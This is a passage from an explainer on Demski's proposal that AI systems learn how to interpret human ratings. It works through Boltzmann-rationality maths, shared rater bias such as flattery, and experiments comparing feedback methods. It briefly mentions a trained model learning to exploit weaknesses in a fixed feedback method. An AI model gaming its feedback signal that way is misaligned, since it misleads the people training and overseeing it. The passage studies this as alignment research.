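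The reply gives the example of Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of human choices. It assumes that people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and that mistakes become rarer as the difference grows. If answer A is better than answer B by an amount d, the chance that a rater picks A is

1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where β describes how careful raters are. With β and d both equal to 1, raters pick the better answer 73% of the time. One rating then multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by about 2.7, so a single careless click does little damage.

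Ten ratings that agree multiply the odds by about 22,000 because the calculation treats the raters' mistakes as independent. If all ten chose A because it flattered them, the system will assign a probability close to 1 to a false conclusion. A fixed method of weighing can therefore correct for careless raters but not for a bias they share, unless its designers knew about the bias and allowed for it. The flattering ChatGPT update suggests that shared biases are common enough to matter.

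The reply's other objection, which is harder for Demski to answer, is that people's feedback may get worse as it gets more general. People who comment on abstract methods often overlook things that would be obvious in a concrete case. Demski partly agrees. He accepts that people can give explicit feedback at only so many levels, but hopes that a system could apply what it learned at one level to the others. For example, a preference for simple explanations is useful at nearly every level.

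Suppose people are right 90% of the time about whether an answer is good, but only 60% of the time about whether a method of interpreting ratings is good. A judgement about an answer multiplies the odds by 9, and a judgement about a method by 1.5. It would take six independent judgements about a method to outweigh one about an answer. But a single judgement about a method could change how the system reads thousands of later ratings, for better if it is correct and for worse if it is mistaken.

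### What would settle the argument?

Researchers could measure two of these figures by giving the same people a set of answers with planted mistakes and a set of interpretation methods with planted flaws, then comparing how many of each they catch. If people do nearly as well on methods as on answers, the main practical objection to Demski's proposal becomes much weaker. If they do little better than chance at spotting flawed methods, a system that learns from their comments on method will mostly learn their mistakes.

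A second experiment could compare the approaches directly. Researchers would train one system with a filter that excludes suspicious ratings, another with a fixed model of rater error, and a third that learns how to interpret ratings. They would plant several kinds of corruption, including careless clicks, a bias that all the raters share, and answers selected from many hidden attempts. At least one kind should be unknown to the systems' designers. The researchers would score each system against correct answers that no system had seen. Williams and colleagues did part of this comparison by testing several filters against no filter, but they did not test a system that learned to interpret feedback.

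Each system would need the same number of trusted answers to learn from. Otherwise the third might do best only because it had more of them. The researchers would also have to train all three long enough for a model to exploit any weakness, since a fixed method can look good until the model learns how to get around it.

If the fixed methods still worked despite the unfamiliar corruption, there would be little reason to take on the difficulties of Demski's approach. If only the third system recovered, researchers would next need to test whether people could still correct it. They could teach it a false lesson, such as that short ratings are always dishonest, and then see whether ordinary feedback, including short ratings, was enough to undo that lesson.
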